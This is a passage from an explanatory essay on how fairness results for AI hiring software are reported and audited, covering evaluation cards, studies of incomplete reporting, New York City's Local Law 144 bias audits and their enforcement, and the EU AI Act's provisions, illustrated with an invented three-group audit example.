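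Companies may also refuse to publish their models or applicants' records. Vladimirova and colleagues suggest that these companies state what they are withholding and why, who had access to it, and how they protected privacy. They should still disclose the test protocol. The employer can publish the decision list, the counts for each group and the eight ratios without revealing how the software computes a score. If privacy rules prevent it from publishing figures for a group of 25, the report can state that an outside auditor checked Group C and that the public figures omit it. The report can't then present the public figures as evidence that the software is fair to Group C.

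Another difficulty is that a manager may read only the first number in a long report. Policy staff told Reuel and colleagues that they have little time to piece together technical details, so Evaluation Cards open with a plain-language summary and show specialists the settings on request. One interviewee described the time saved as "huge". That is encouraging, but it comes from a small set of interviews by the project's own team, and formal usability tests are still to come. Tomar hasn't tested the nine fields with regulators or purchasers either.

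The employer's report could open with a summary like this:

> The software invited 40% of applicants in Group A, 34% in Group B and 24% in Group C. C's rate was less than four-fifths of A's in all eight planned analyses. Group C had only 25 applicants, so the result is uncertain, and we do not claim that the software meets our standard.

A more detailed report can also give companies an excuse to ignore a problem. Once readers know that seeds, prompts and processors affect results, a company may dismiss any unwelcome gap as noise. Zhang and Chu anticipate this and point out that a stability interval that doesn't cross the limit gives no reason to discount the verdict. The employer can't blame the way it counts repeat applicants, because both ways of counting them give a ratio below 0.8. It can reasonably point to the small sample, but that is a reason to collect more data.

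Critics of standard forms worry that companies will complete them without changing their practices, and look responsible for having done so. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that their card standardises disclosure without defining what is fair, so readers can see the assumptions and dispute them. This addresses the concern that a standard form makes fairness judgements look more objective than they are, but not the concern that entries may be dishonest or careless. For example, a team could run eighty analyses and report eight. A registered plan makes this harder to hide, as does software that automatically logs every run, provided that an outsider can inspect the log.

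### Whether authors follow the checklists

Most of the evidence shows incomplete reporting. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022), in *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, compared 152 articles with the original TRIPOD checklist and found that the median article met 38.7% of the items. All of these articles predate TRIPOD+AI, and their authors may never have tried to follow the original checklist, so the result shows that reporting needs to improve more than it shows that the standard failed.

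Developers also complete model cards selectively. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A fairness result would normally appear in the evaluation section.

When NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, about three-quarters of accepted papers came with code, compared with about half the year before, according to Pineau and colleagues. The checklist may explain only part of the increase, because the conference also adopted a policy that encouraged authors to share code, and the practice was already spreading. It is also easier to verify that a paper shared its code than that it reported every analysis.

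Reuel and colleagues measured public reporting on a much larger scale, using their own criteria instead of one of these checklists. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% were missing at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% were missing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. No benchmark record linked to a preregistered plan.

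The median benchmark had a documentation score of 10.7%, or 3 of the scheme's 28 fields. This probably understates how much information exists, because the software found a matching documentation record for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably had no record, though a paper may describe it well.

Results came from only one party for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Of 181 sets of results for the same metric from more than one organisation, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be sampling error, which the comparison does not account for, but a reader of a single report would not have known about any of them.

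Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Developers know their own settings, so they didn't omit them for lack of access. Part of the difference may come from format, since standard testing software records settings automatically and a company's blog post doesn't. Developers could remove that doubt by publishing the log with the score.

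## What audit laws require and what they leave open

Unlike a voluntary checklist, a law can compel reporting. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require published bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers may use an automated tool to screen applicants or staff seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

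The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### New York City's formula

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets these requirements:

| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
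| Who audits? | Someone who had no part in making, selling or using the tool, and who has no job with the employer or vendor and no significant financial stake in either |
| Which groups? | Men and women, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of the two |
| Which metric? | The impact ratio. For a tool that only gives scores, the share of each group above the median score replaces the selection rate |
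| Which data? | Records of the tool's actual use by one or more employers, or test data if there are too few records |
| What must the employer publish? | The date and data source, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the number of applicants, the rate and the impact ratio for each category |

If Groups A, B and C in the invented audit were official categories, the auditor could not merge B and C. The auditor could add other metrics but could not replace the impact ratio with a more favorable one.

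The rule requires the number of applicants and the rate in each category, so a reader with some statistical training can work out a confidence interval. It doesn't require the interval itself or results under any alternative analysis.

### Leaving out a small category

The city's exemption for categories below 2% of the data would let the auditor drop Group C (1.75%) from the impact ratios, which would raise the lowest ratio from 0.60 to 0.85. The summary must still give the auditor's reason for the exclusion, the number of applicants in C (25) and C's selection rate (24%). Readers can recover the missing ratio of 0.60 by dividing 24% by Group A's 40%, but it won't appear among the published ratios.

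The exemption could change the result of the city's own worked example, which has about 2,570 applicants and 23 impact ratios. The only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American and Alaska Native women. These 17 women make up 0.7% of the data, so an auditor could exclude them. If the auditor excluded every category below 2%, the lowest ratio would be 0.806. The 0.789 ratio is weak evidence in any case, because it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected eight of the 17 women instead of seven.

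A minimum percentage is a poor test of whether a group is large enough to measure, and a minimum number of people would work better. The rule's second example has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, whom the auditor must include because they make up 2.4% of the data. Three of the four scored above the median. Their 75% rate ties for the highest among the combined categories, so the rates for the other categories are divided by it. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the other categories' ratios would have fallen by a quarter. Yet if an employer had 100,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a group of 1,900, which is enough people to estimate a selection rate to within about two percentage points.

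Auditors also apply the formula differently. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. The main reason was that auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison group. Suppose the software had selected 12 of Group C's 25 members, a rate of 0.48. Dividing by C's rate gives Group B a ratio of 0.71. If the auditor considers C too small to be the comparison group and divides by Group A's rate instead, B's ratio is 0.85 and C's is 1.20.

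### Choices outside the formula

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The choice of data can matter most. An employer with three years of its own records may base the audit on those alone or pool them with other employers' records. If the lowest ratio is 0.70 in its own data and 0.90 in the pooled data, it can publish the 0.90 and leave out the 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted the audit.

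The rule allows test data when an employer has too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, but it doesn't define that phrase or set a minimum number of records. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. Some auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. In a large sample, random scores will tend to look fair even if the tool treats real applicants unfairly.

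For tools that give scores, the formula itself is questionable because few employers interview everyone who scores above the median. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 10,000 people each have normally distributed scores with the same spread, but the second group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower.

| Cut-off | First group above it | Second group above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
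| The median, as the rule requires | 5,398 | 4,602 | 0.85 |
| The top 10%, whom the employer interviews | 1,174 | 826 | 0.70 |

The official ratio is above 0.8, but the ratio among people who get interviews is well below 0.8, and the auditor can miss this even when following every instruction.

Many applicants also don't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some people, and in several it was missing for more people than not. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change each result. If a group has $n$ known members, of whom the tool selected $k$, and $x$ applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

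$$\frac{k}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k+x}{n+x}.$$

If 40 applicants' group is unknown, Group B's selection rate could be as low as $136/440$, if all 40 belong to Group B and the tool rejected them, or as high as $176/440$, if they all belong to Group B and the tool selected them. If Group A's rate stays at 0.40, B's impact ratio is between 0.77 and 1.00. In the published audits that gave the necessary counts, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption. The figure fell to 28% under the assumption that the unknown applicants were distributed across groups like the known ones.

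Auditors could narrow these limits by using the number of unknown applicants the tool selected, which they normally already have. Suppose it selected 20 of the 40. B's ratio would be lowest, at 0.81, if the 20 rejected were all members of B, and highest, at 0.93, if the 20 selected were all members of B, so it stays above 0.8 either way. The rule requires employers to publish the number of unknown applicants but not how many of them the tool selected.

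### What employers have published

Few employers have posted audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including human judgement. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and an outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing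 audit is a violation.

The reported results were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, however, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. The percentages differ partly because the second counts audits rather than ratios, and a complete audit contains 23 ratios. If each ratio had a 9-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of complete audits would contain at least one. Some of the low ratios may also be chance results in very small categories.

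The published audits may look better than the unpublished ones would. An employer that posts a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. The maximum fine for not posting an audit is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a bad result therefore has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

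### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department that enforces the law had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

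*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, performs such audits. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to look into why it received so few complaints or to investigate all 17 problems. Those problems therefore remain allegations, and the two offices' counts, 1 and 17, may differ partly because one office read the rules more strictly.

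The department has become more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. Stricter enforcement could expose missing audits and invented test data, but it can't make employers report a confidence interval or a second analysis, because the rule requires neither.

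### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies hiring software as high-risk and places most duties on the developer, but it doesn't prescribe a fairness metric, a list of groups to compare or a maximum gap between them.

Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias.

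Developers must also keep the technical documentation described in Annex IV. It includes the main design choices and the reasons for them, the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, the system's accuracy for specific groups, and all test reports, signed and dated. The test reports could be useful to a regulator because, if a developer tested three ways of forming groups and wrote a report on each, the file should contain all three. But the file is for regulators rather than the public, and developers of hiring software generally assess their own compliance, without the independent auditor that New York requires.

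None of these provisions explicitly requires a confidence interval or results under alternative analyses. A developer could give a reason for merging Groups B and C and never compute the gap with the two groups separate. A regulator might object that this examination for bias was inadequate, but would have to rely on the provisions' general wording.

These duties don't yet apply to hiring software. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

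A technical standard could settle some of the open questions before then. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on one for managing bias, prEN 18283, which was still a draft at the start of 2026. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, regulators must presume that a developer who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. But a standard that only requires developers to choose suitable metrics would leave them about as much freedom as the Act does.

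### A fixed formula or an open standard

New York's approach makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis and easier to compare results. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits because the law required every auditor to compute the same ratios for the same groups. But auditors must use these ratios even where they fit badly. The median cutoff misrepresents selection by an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants. The impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool rejects qualified people from one group more often than from another. The law also doesn't require auditors to test for differences by age or disability.

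An open standard lets developers choose a metric that fits the harm. A developer of hiring software could compare error rates among qualified applicants, or test for discrimination against older workers. But a developer who chooses the metric and groups after seeing the results can pick the ones that give the verdict they want. New York allows less discretion, yet some auditors interviewed by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) for *Auditing Work* still feared that the room for interpretation would let bad actors cherry-pick.

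Regulators could require everyone to publish a small, fixed set of results alongside a declared set of alternatives. In New York, employers could keep publishing the current ratios and add an interval for each one, the ratio at the cut-off they use, separate results for their own and pooled data, and the number of selected applicants whose demographic group is unknown. Auditors could calculate most of this from records they already need. Other metrics and groups would remain optional, but auditors would have to name them before seeing the results and report them all.

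Requiring a more revealing report gives employers a stronger reason to claim that the law doesn't cover them. New York's experience suggests that this matters more than the choice of formula, since most of the employers in the 2023 search had published nothing to analyse. Such a rule would need a definition of scope that outsiders can check, such as one covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the recruiter claims to give it.
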